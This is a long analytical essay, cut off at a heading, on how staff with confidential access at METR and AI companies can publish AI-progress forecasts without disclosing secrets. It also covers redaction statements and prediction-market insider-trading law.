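A sudden change of view is less revealing if a public event explains it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when she was working at METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She cited METR's published estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Half the growth she had expected by December had apparently arrived by early March. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours,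 and she did not take it literally. Even so, it is enough to explain why she changed her mind, so readers have little reason to suspect that she had seen something nonpublic at her new job.

### Could an outsider have reached the same number?

A natural test for disclosure is whether someone with only public data could have arrived at the same forecast. If so, the forecaster can argue that she has revealed no nonpublic information.

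A forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shows how the test works. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He says he reached this view from "all the publicly available information". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that his case relies mainly on benchmark trends and that he gave a 30% chance by 2027.

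Clark's May 2026 forecast passes because his number is within the range that outsiders could defend. Independent forecasters were reaching similar numbers around that time. In August, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, though that milestone is not identical to Clark's.

The weakness of the test is that insiders choose which public argument to endorse. In the same weeks, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2030. Clark could have endorsed that slower view, and might well have if Anthropic's internal models had stopped improving. His readers can therefore infer that nothing he had seen at Anthropic made rapid progress look implausible. They learn little from this, because they would expect an Anthropic founder to lean that way anyway, but they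 learn more than they would if an outsider had published the same essay.

Under a stricter test, an insider would publish a forecast only if she would have published the same number at the same time had the private results been disappointing. Few could be sure of this, because someone who already knows how an experiment turned out will find the public arguments for that outcome more convincing than she otherwise would. But if everyone who failed the stricter test kept quiet, their silence would also be informative, so no rule can reduce the disclosure to zero. The ordinary test at least limits the disclosure to an endorsement of something readers could have worked out for themselves.

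Aschenbrenner's planning line can be judged in the same way. OpenAI had said publicly in 2023 that it wanted to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) within four years, which meant by 2027. A deadline for safety research is not quite a forecast of AGI, so an employee who wrote down the date of AGI would have confirmed how people inside the company understood the deadline. The disclosure was small if it revealed nothing else.

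The test should also count evidence as public only if any reader can look it up. Aschenbrenner later published an essay predicting AGI by 2027, and *Former OpenAI researcher shares the next 10 years of AI* quotes him as saying he based it on "publicly available information, my own ideas, general field knowledge, or SF gossip". Gossip in San Francisco can include confidential results. Shlegeris writes that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. A forecaster who counts rumours as public evidence could therefore pass the test with an argument that began as a leak.

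Cotra's response to METR's report on Anthropic comes close to meeting this standard, even though she works at METR. She states that she did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, and she shows each step of her calculation:

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.
2. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
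3. Researchers need computing power as well as time to test their ideas. If the two matter about equally, AI must multiply researchers' work by the square of that factor, or four to nine.
4. Good ideas become harder to find, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps a factor of ten.

Readers can dispute any of these assumptions without confidential information. The calculation also shows that publishing one number can reveal another. After METR published an estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, outsiders could estimate how much AI was helping the company's researchers. Cotra notes that her result is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff report, though those self-reports may well be exaggerated.

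### How much insiders know

A forecast can't reveal more than the forecaster knows, so it matters how much more insiders know than outsiders. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, compares the private information he would get by working at a leading AI company with knowing today everything he will know some number of months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to him at 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers.

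He isn't very sure of the number, and he was judging the information's usefulness for making AI safe, not for forecasting. He thinks insiders' most important private knowledge concerns how companies train their models to behave well, which is little help in predicting when the next capability will arrive. He is also better connected than most outsiders, so the gap for an ordinary reader is probably larger.

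If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 50% in 2.5 months. That is far less than the fivefold spread among honest extrapolations of public data.

Sometimes the advantage has been much larger. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The company kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. At the current pace, time horizons grow almost sixfold in ten months.

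Insiders have also been surprised. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most employees of American AI companies had expected. Employees could not learn how the public would react, or what a competitor was about to release, by testing their own company's models.

#### Why the advantage may grow

Shlegeris expected competition to shrink the advantage in the short term, because companies that fear being overtaken release their models quickly. But he expected the advantage to grow if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled well ahead. That company could keep its best model for itself. It might also sell finished products that reveal little about the model underneath, and its employees might gossip less.

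Signs of this reversal had appeared by November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' researchers, and some people were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, who may have been especially worried about safety, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But public mathematical proofs produced by unreleased models support the claim that the gap is large. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would leave outsiders further behind.

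The gap already affects forecasts. Data from Anthropic's internal models make it untenable to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the company's public models could still make that argument. A constant delay would also hide more growth if progress sped up. If time horizons doubled every two months, a 2.5-month delay would hide a 2.4-fold increase.

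Outsiders may, however, learn from some disclosures that a strong model exists long before they can use it. A California law, SB 53, requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally, and Anthropic now publishes some results from its internal models.

### What insiders had already said

Mowshowitz objects for a different reason to the idea that an insider's forecast reveals a secret. He was surprised that METR's report on Anthropic surprised so many people, because those with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its published safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had publicly repeated Dario Amodei's warning that development was quickly becoming too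 fast to keep safe. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their forecasts a lot in November had made a mistake earlier.

If he is right, one more warning from an employee reveals very little. Readers who have taken the earlier warnings into account start from a higher probability and expect insiders to say this sort of thing.

But people had a defensible reason to ignore the warnings. Leaders of AI companies have predicted rapid progress for years and use those predictions to raise money, so many readers treat them like the habitual optimist in the table. METR's staff had not expected the acceleration and had much less to gain from announcing it, so their conclusion deserved more weight. It gave readers another reason to believe a claim much like the one the companies had been making publicly for some time.

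Readers gave weight to METR's conclusions even where they could not see the evidence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether AI research might soon slow down for lack of computing power to test new ideas at large scale. Davidson counts METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks as evidence against this, although Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, but the statement shifted his expert view slightly because he knew METR had seen more than he had.

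### Pace, existence and method

A forecast can reveal that progress is fast, that a particular model exists, or how a company achieved a result, and people who disagree about disclosure often confuse the three.

Most insiders' forecasts reveal only that progress is fast. Companies now say this themselves, and Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about it. Knowing that somebody else has a better model isn't enough to build one. The information could still do harm, for instance by persuading a competitor to cut corners to catch up, but it is also what governments and the public most need in order to prepare.

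A forecast is more likely to reveal that a particular model exists if it names a narrow capability and a close date. "AI research will probably be automated by 2028" doesn't point to any particular model, but "An AI will solve this problem by March" may well point to one if it comes from someone at a company that has been working on the problem. Competitors could change their release plans in response to such a forecast, and traders could profit from it. METR takes this risk seriously enough to use an animal codename for each unreleased model, even in conversations where everyone already knows which model is meant.

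Companies guard their methods most closely. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A probability alone reveals almost no such information, but the reasoning behind it might. In 2022, Google DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which showed that developers should train smaller models on more data for the same computing budget. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this, according to Shlegeris. If one of them had publicly forecast before the publication that the best new models would be smaller, and had explained why, competitors would have learned how to use their computing budgets better.

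Pessimistic forecasts can reveal methods too. Shlegeris believes OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up one promising approach, training AI agents by trial and error on tasks with many steps, would not produce massive gains by itself. If one of them had cited that in a forecast of slower progress, competitors could have avoided an expensive experiment.

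## Forecasting with confidential access

AI companies give METR's staff access to unreleased models and show them internal documents. The same people give talks, write blog posts and answer journalists' questions. In February 2026 METR described the rules its staff follow when they speak or write publicly.

### METR's confidentiality policy

METR assigns everything its staff know to one of six levels of confidentiality. Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted, and only the researchers evaluating such a model can see its outputs. Most of METR's staff therefore have no results from these models to reveal, although outsiders may assume they do.

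The main rule for public comments on an AI developer is that staff must support them with public information alone and say that they are doing so. Readers can then check the argument without trusting the speaker, and if a company asks where a claim came from, the speaker can cite a public source.

METR also asks staff to avoid sweeping comparisons. They may compare particular documents or results, for example by saying that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one model better than another at autonomous tasks. They should avoid saying that a company "has nothing that comes close" to some capability, because that claim covers everything the company has, including models that few outsiders have seen. Coming from a METR researcher, it would sound like inside knowledge of those models, even if she had not seen them and was guessing. METR makes an exception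 for official communications, which an organisation can check before release.

METR's warning about public prediction markets makes sense because each forecast there is a timestamped number. Suppose an evaluator raises her probability of a new record from 30% to 60% the day after her team gets access to a model. Anyone following her account can see the size and date of the change, and no public argument explains either. Even a colleague who knows nothing about the model can cause trouble, because people watching the market can't tell which METR staff are testing it.

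Confirming that METR does not have access to something can also reveal information, so METR gives staff standard responses to sensitive questions and has new employees practise them in live mock questioning. They need the practice because refusing to deny a false claim feels rude and slightly absurd.

METR evidently expects people to leak by accident more often than on purpose. It also warns about thin walls and about meeting titles shown on displays outside rooms, and it logs slips and near misses and reviews each one.

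Because these rules limit what the people who know most about a model can say, the public hears more from people who know less. METR's staff can partly make up for this by publishing their own estimates from public evidence. In July 2026, for example, Kwa (2026) estimated how much AI was multiplying the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from Anthropic's published statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every economic model he tried then gave a multiplier above two from coding agents alone. He labelled the conclusion as his own opinion, noted that others at METR disagreed, and said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

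METR had already reviewed confidential material from Anthropic by then, so a suspicious reader could wonder whether something heard in the office made this calculation seem worth publishing. The reader can judge the calculation without settling that, because its weakest step is the assumption about code quality, which anyone can see and reject.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code counts could not show whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, so METR needed the company's own records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. Brinsa notes that they did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic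 could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

One of the most useful things METR learned was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, 1.9 times, implies roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR published several other figures alongside it:

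| Speed relative to the earlier period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Main estimate, from the scores of Anthropic's models |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval, allowing only for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Other ways of analysing the benchmark data |
| 1.4 times | Estimate using models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR would not be surprised by a true figure near either end |

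A forecaster who quotes only the 95% interval makes the result look more certain than it is. The interval doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone might be the better guide. Forecasts that extend the trend into 2027 depend heavily on which explanation is right.

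Most of the team agreed with the overall conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed. That conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers can be graded, and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work. Such limits are easily lost when others report the finding. AP (2026), for example, opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

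#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff put their own speed-up at 12 times in informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

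Applying the 80% to the 1.4 for all developers gives an AI-driven factor of about 1.3, instead of the 1.7 that forecasters have used. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. It could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

METR also gave reasons it might be wrong. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison, and its best models are close to the top of many benchmarks. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

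### How a redaction statement works

Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's report without METR's agreement. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Under that bargain, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely but had to leave out most of the key evidence for them, as it explains in a notice at the top of the report. A table further down lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

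Without such a notice, readers who found the published case thin could not tell whether METR had nothing more or had more that it could not show. In this case they know it had more. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that a stronger argument exists than the one it could make public.

Most earlier redactions mattered less. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of it affected the conclusions. METR stated that nothing redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report* was important, except where noted in the text. The four companies that took part could decide which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

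A report with no redactions can still depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. A statement about redactions is therefore most useful alongside a list of the evidence. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) listed the public and nonpublic evidence under separate headings.

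#### What readers can conclude without the evidence

The November report gives readers two pieces of real evidence. Most of a small team of specialists believed, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Anthropic was willing to let METR publish this.

But readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to the verdict. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other evaluators with the same access might have reached a different number. Readers also can't treat the published evidence as a fair sample of the whole, because Anthropic chose what to remove and said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence would therefore probably explain why Anthropic sped up, which is what a forecaster most needs to know to judge whether the acceleration will last.

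A redaction statement also doesn't cover evidence that nobody collected. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this too, but the public learned nothing about the division.

Repeating a conclusion does not add evidence for it. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR's report, so treating their revised forecasts as further support for its conclusion counts the same eleven weeks of work several times.

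#### Whether to trust METR's judgement

METR acknowledged in the November report that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It can avoid depending on companies for access only when it evaluates models that are already public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations that the organisation carried out with no company involvement, including those of DeepSeek's models.

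METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is the best evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic's staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

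METR was asking there both whether a claim is true and whether the published evidence shows it. The public version of METR's own November report falls short on the second question. METR more or less admits this, writing that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

People disagree about whether Anthropic needed to redact so much. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who worries about a race between AI companies, because publishing the evidence might speed up what METR was measuring.

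Cotra had argued the opposing view in September. The science of these risks is young, she says, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could simply check. Financial auditors apply rules tested over decades, while AI evaluators have to invent theirs during the audit, and other researchers can't improve those rules without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He also thinks Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

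Delaying release of the evidence might satisfy both sides better than redacting it permanently. Training methods lose their commercial value as competitors catch up, so Anthropic could agree to release the evidence after a year or two. That would be too late to help anyone forecasting 2027, but readers could then check whether METR's judgement had deserved their trust.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

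A company can also leave out something important without redacting any evidence. For example, Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI.

In the private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

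The two versions are consistent. If Anthropic's best guess was just under two, and it suspected that even this was too high, then "not yet" was an honest summary. But the public sentence is much less informative, because it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2. Readers needed to know how close the company was to two, because two was also a warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

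METR is right about this, and commercial secrecy is a weak excuse here, because replacing "not yet" with "nearly" would have revealed nothing to competitors about Anthropic's methods. METR found both that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold and that the risk of catastrophe was low. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Forecasters who summarise confidential estimates can avoid the problem by removing the details but keeping the central value and the uncertainty around it. "Probably a little under two, with a real chance that it is higher" reveals no data and would have prepared readers for what METR published three months later.

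### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's method depends on employees talking to it candidly. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely they can do so.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". AP covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals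 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's position rests on the reasonable principle that being allowed to work with an evaluator does not entitle an employee to share every document they can open. A company that gives outsiders access has to know what it has shown them, and METR restricts sensitive information even among its own staff. If individual employees decided what to pass on, companies would probably give evaluators less access.

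Another argument for the researchers' position applies beyond their own case. Evaluators learn things from conversation that they can't learn from approved documents, such as which measurements the staff distrust. If employees think a badly judged message to METR could end their careers, they will stick to what the company has already cleared. METR's interviews would then add little to the approved documents, and readers of the published report couldn't tell.

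Outsiders don't know enough about what the three researchers shared, or had permission to share, to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if the researchers broke a rule, the way OpenAI enforced it could have frightened others into silence. Companies and evaluators could prevent some of these disputes by writing down, before the work begins, which subjects employees may discuss, through which channels, and whom to ask when unsure. An evaluator could then report whether the company kept to those terms, as METR reports redactions.

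### Staff who leave forecasting organisations

Forecasters also learn things from people who have no contract with them. In April 2025 three employees of Epoch AI, one of them a co-founder, left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their departure led users of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, to argue about what people may do with knowledge gained at a forecasting organisation.

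Critics argue that researchers talk openly to forecasters because they trust that the conversations will help the public prepare for advanced AI. If forecasters can use what they learn to speed up AI, the critics say, researchers will tell the next forecaster less, and public forecasts will get worse. This can happen even if no conversation contains a secret, because knowing which problems well-informed people consider close to solved is valuable to anyone starting a company.

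Defenders argue that people inevitably take their general understanding with them when they change jobs, and that those who never promised to work only on safety have broken no promise. They also argue that a forecasting organisation that hired only people who shared its funders' worries about AI would produce worse forecasts, because nobody on the staff would challenge the assumptions they had in common.

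Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different kinds of knowledge. Former staff should be free to use their skills and general views. They should keep protecting what someone told them in confidence, even if no contract requires it, because that person had no reason to think the promise would expire when the listener changed jobs. The hard cases fall in between, such as an unpublished opinion shared over lunch with no mention of confidentiality. The simplest remedy is for forecasters to say at the start of such a conversation how they might use what they hear, and for the other person to say what is off limits.

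A conflict of interest can arise before anyone changes jobs. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Readers can't tell whether the prospect of a job affected anyone's judgement, but they know that METR checked.

### Deciding what to say

Someone with confidential access who wants to make a forecast, or has to answer a question about one, can work through four steps in order.

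1. *Say it* if you have neither seen nor heard anything nonpublic that bears on the question. State this where readers might assume otherwise, as Cotra did when she wrote about METR's assessment of Anthropic.
2. *Say it from public evidence only* if you do know something nonpublic, but can make the whole argument from sources that any reader can look up. Show the calculation. If you no longer believe the result because of what you have seen, don't present it as your own forecast. If even a labelled calculation would mislead people, say nothing.
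3. *Decline in a standard form* if the question is about a particular unreleased model, a release date, a rumour or your own access. Use the same words whether the true answer is yes, no or "I don't know".
4. *Seek clearance* if the public needs to know something that only the confidential evidence can show. Ask for permission to publish the conclusion, its uncertainty and a redaction statement. It is best to agree on this before seeing the evidence, because a company has less reason to refuse when neither side knows what the answer will be.

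Suppose someone at a conference asks an evaluator whether METR will report an 80% time horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2027. If she has seen no unreleased results, she can give her probability and explain it. If she is testing a new model, she can describe what the four-month and seven-month trends imply and say that she is only extending published data. If the questioner then asks whether some company already has a model that good, she says she doesn't comment on unreleased models. She would have given the same answer a year earlier, before she had seen one. If her tests convince her that both public trends are badly wrong, and people are basing important plans on them, she asks her employer and the company what they can publish.

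## Legal and contractual limits on what insiders may say or trade

Someone who knows a confidential fact about an AI model can state an opinion influenced by it, disclose it, or trade on it. People often confuse these acts, but different rules apply to each. For example, an engineer may know that her company will release a model on Thursday. She gives an opinion if she says that AI will progress quickly this year, and she discloses a confidential fact if she tells a friend about the release. If she buys contracts that pay out if the model appears by Friday, she is trading on the fact, even if she never mentions the release.

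Most of the rules below are American, because most of the leading companies and nearly all the cases are.

### What an employment contract covers

Employees of AI companies typically sign an agreement to keep almost anything they learn at work confidential. Trade-secret law protects less, covering only information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method easily qualifies, but a release date might not.

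Confidentiality agreements rarely forbid opinions as such, but employers can still punish employees for expressing them. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private employers, who can fire most American employees for any reason the law does not prohibit. Some contracts also restrict opinions directly. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

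### When information is material and nonpublic

People with a duty of confidence may not trade on *material nonpublic information*. Information is nonpublic until the company has released it widely and investors have had time to react. It is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 10% chance that a new model will double a company's value can therefore matter more than the certain launch of a minor product.

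A fact that matters little to shareholders can still decide a bet. Whether a model is released on Thursday or the following Tuesday hardly changes its developer's value, but it can determine whether an event contract pays a dollar or nothing. *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*, a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, therefore advises employers to include facts relevant to event contracts in their definition of material information.

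An AI company's secrets can also be material to other companies' shares. In 2024 a federal jury in California found a drug-company employee liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar company after learning that his employer was about to be sold. An engineer could face the same claim if she knew that her employer's next model was very good at hacking and bet against the shares of cybersecurity companies.

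Commodities law is more permissive. Its main rule against fraud comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. Levin and colleagues explain that trading on information others lack is fraud under this rule only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to whoever it came from. A farmer may trade on what he knows about his own harvest, but an employee who bets on her employer's secrets has usually breached such a duty.

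Levin and colleagues treat bets by people who can influence the outcome as a separate risk. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket once implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce the following year that it had developed AGI. OpenAI chooses whether to make that announcement, so a few of its executives could determine the outcome of the bet.

### Bets on AI releases

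OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, but did not identify the employee or the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a repost of Wired's February 2026 report, calls it the first confirmed dismissal of this kind at a large technology company.

Other suspicions rest on trading records, which anyone can inspect because Polymarket runs on a public blockchain. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Unusual Whales, a financial data service, has flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades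 on OpenAI since March 2023. One new account bet that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him, won over $16,000, and never bet again.

These patterns justify an investigation but don't prove that anyone cheated. Winning accounts are easy to find afterwards, and nobody looks as hard for new accounts that made similar bets and lost. A rumour can also bring in many new bettors at once. The dismissal is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could compare the employee's trades with what they knew.

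OpenAI's policy forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. The gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars its employees from any position in a prediction market connected to the company, according to Intelligize. This broader ban is easier to enforce because the employer doesn't have to show what the employee knew. Employees give up very little under it, and AI companies would be wise to copy it.

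### Cases that set the rule

The outcome of the two most important prosecutions of 2026 will affect anyone who bets on a model release, although neither case is about AI.

Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier, allegedly helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's then leader, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he spent $33,934 on Polymarket contracts before the raid and made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty. When the trial opened on 8 December, his lawyer told jurors that he had used no nonpublic information and that nobody had yet ordered the raid when he placed the bets (Associated Press, *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture*, 2026).

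Van Dyke's lawyer wanted to argue that he had kept his nondisclosure agreements, since he told nobody about the raid. The judge ruled that the lawyer can't present this to jurors as a defence to insider trading, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). The ruling matters to other employees because keeping information secret does not entitle them to profit from it.

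Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer in Switzerland, faces charges over bets on which celebrities would top Google's search rankings for 2025. Prosecutors say he looked up the confidential rankings, bet about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. In September he asked the court to dismiss the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports his lawyers' arguments that the bets were not financial instruments, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the rankings had no commercial value to Google.

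Two of these arguments would matter in a case about AI. Commodities fraud requires the contracts to count as *swaps*, a type of derivative whose payment can depend on an event with economic consequences. In Van Dyke's case, three of the five charges could depend on this. In *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), the law firm Sidley expects prosecutors to find the swap argument harder to make for contracts on search rankings than for contracts on Maduro's capture, which could have affected oil prices. Wire fraud requires the information to be the employer's property. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the conviction of a manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, partly because the information he had traded on was not central to its business.

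| | Maduro's capture | Google's search rankings | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider economic consequences | Plausible, for example through oil prices | Harder to show; mainly Google's own revenue | Plausible for a major model, which can move other companies' shares |
| Commercial value of the secret | Less important, because other charges cover government secrets | Disputed | Clear for test results and methods, less clear for a date alone |

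The last column is an inference, since no court has yet decided a case about an AI release. An insider who bets on a release would be relying on unsettled law and could lose her job whatever the courts decide.

A separate law bars government employees from trading on confidential government information, and the CFTC used it for the first time against Van Dyke. The law would presumably apply to an official who tests unreleased AI models and bets on what they can do.

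Detection is also improving. Polymarket reported Van Dyke's trades to the authorities and has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). A new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

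### Does insider trading make forecasts more accurate?

If a contract on Thursday's release trades at 30 cents and the engineer keeps buying until it costs 80, everyone who watches the price learns that a release is likely. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praising the site because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Some economists have defended insider trading in shares on the same grounds since the 1960s. They are right, at least, that prices can't reflect facts that nobody is willing to trade on.

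An insider's profits come from other traders' losses. Suppose a trader believes that a contract paying $1 if an event happens is worth 30 cents, and offers to sell it at 35. She expects to make 5 cents from each ordinary buyer, but loses 65 cents to each buyer who knows that the event will happen. If more than one buyer in 14 is an insider, she loses money overall. She will then charge more or stop trading, and the market will lose the ordinary traders whose opinions it was supposed to combine.

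Insiders who can bet also have reason to hide what they know until they have bought enough, to steal information from colleagues, or to delay a release by a day. Companies would respond by telling fewer employees, and perhaps fewer outside evaluators, about new models. The public would gain very little in return, because forty hours' warning of a web browser's release helps almost nobody prepare. Advance knowledge of how fast AI research is accelerating would be far more useful, but a published forecast with its reasoning conveys that better than an anonymous bet.

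### When an AI company sells shares to the public

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. US law restricts what a company may say around such an offering, so that investors rely on its prospectus rather than publicity. Before filing its plans with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company generally may not seek buyers, except by sounding out large investors. After filing, its written sales material must meet the rules for a prospectus. The restrictions on publicity usually last until 25 days after the offering, or about mid-December for Anthropic.

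During this time a company can still publish routine facts about its products for customers. If the company isn't yet on the stock market, that exception doesn't cover forecasts, so a chief executive's prediction about next year's models could count as an illegal attempt to sell shares. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering, and Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

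#### Forecasts with proper cautions

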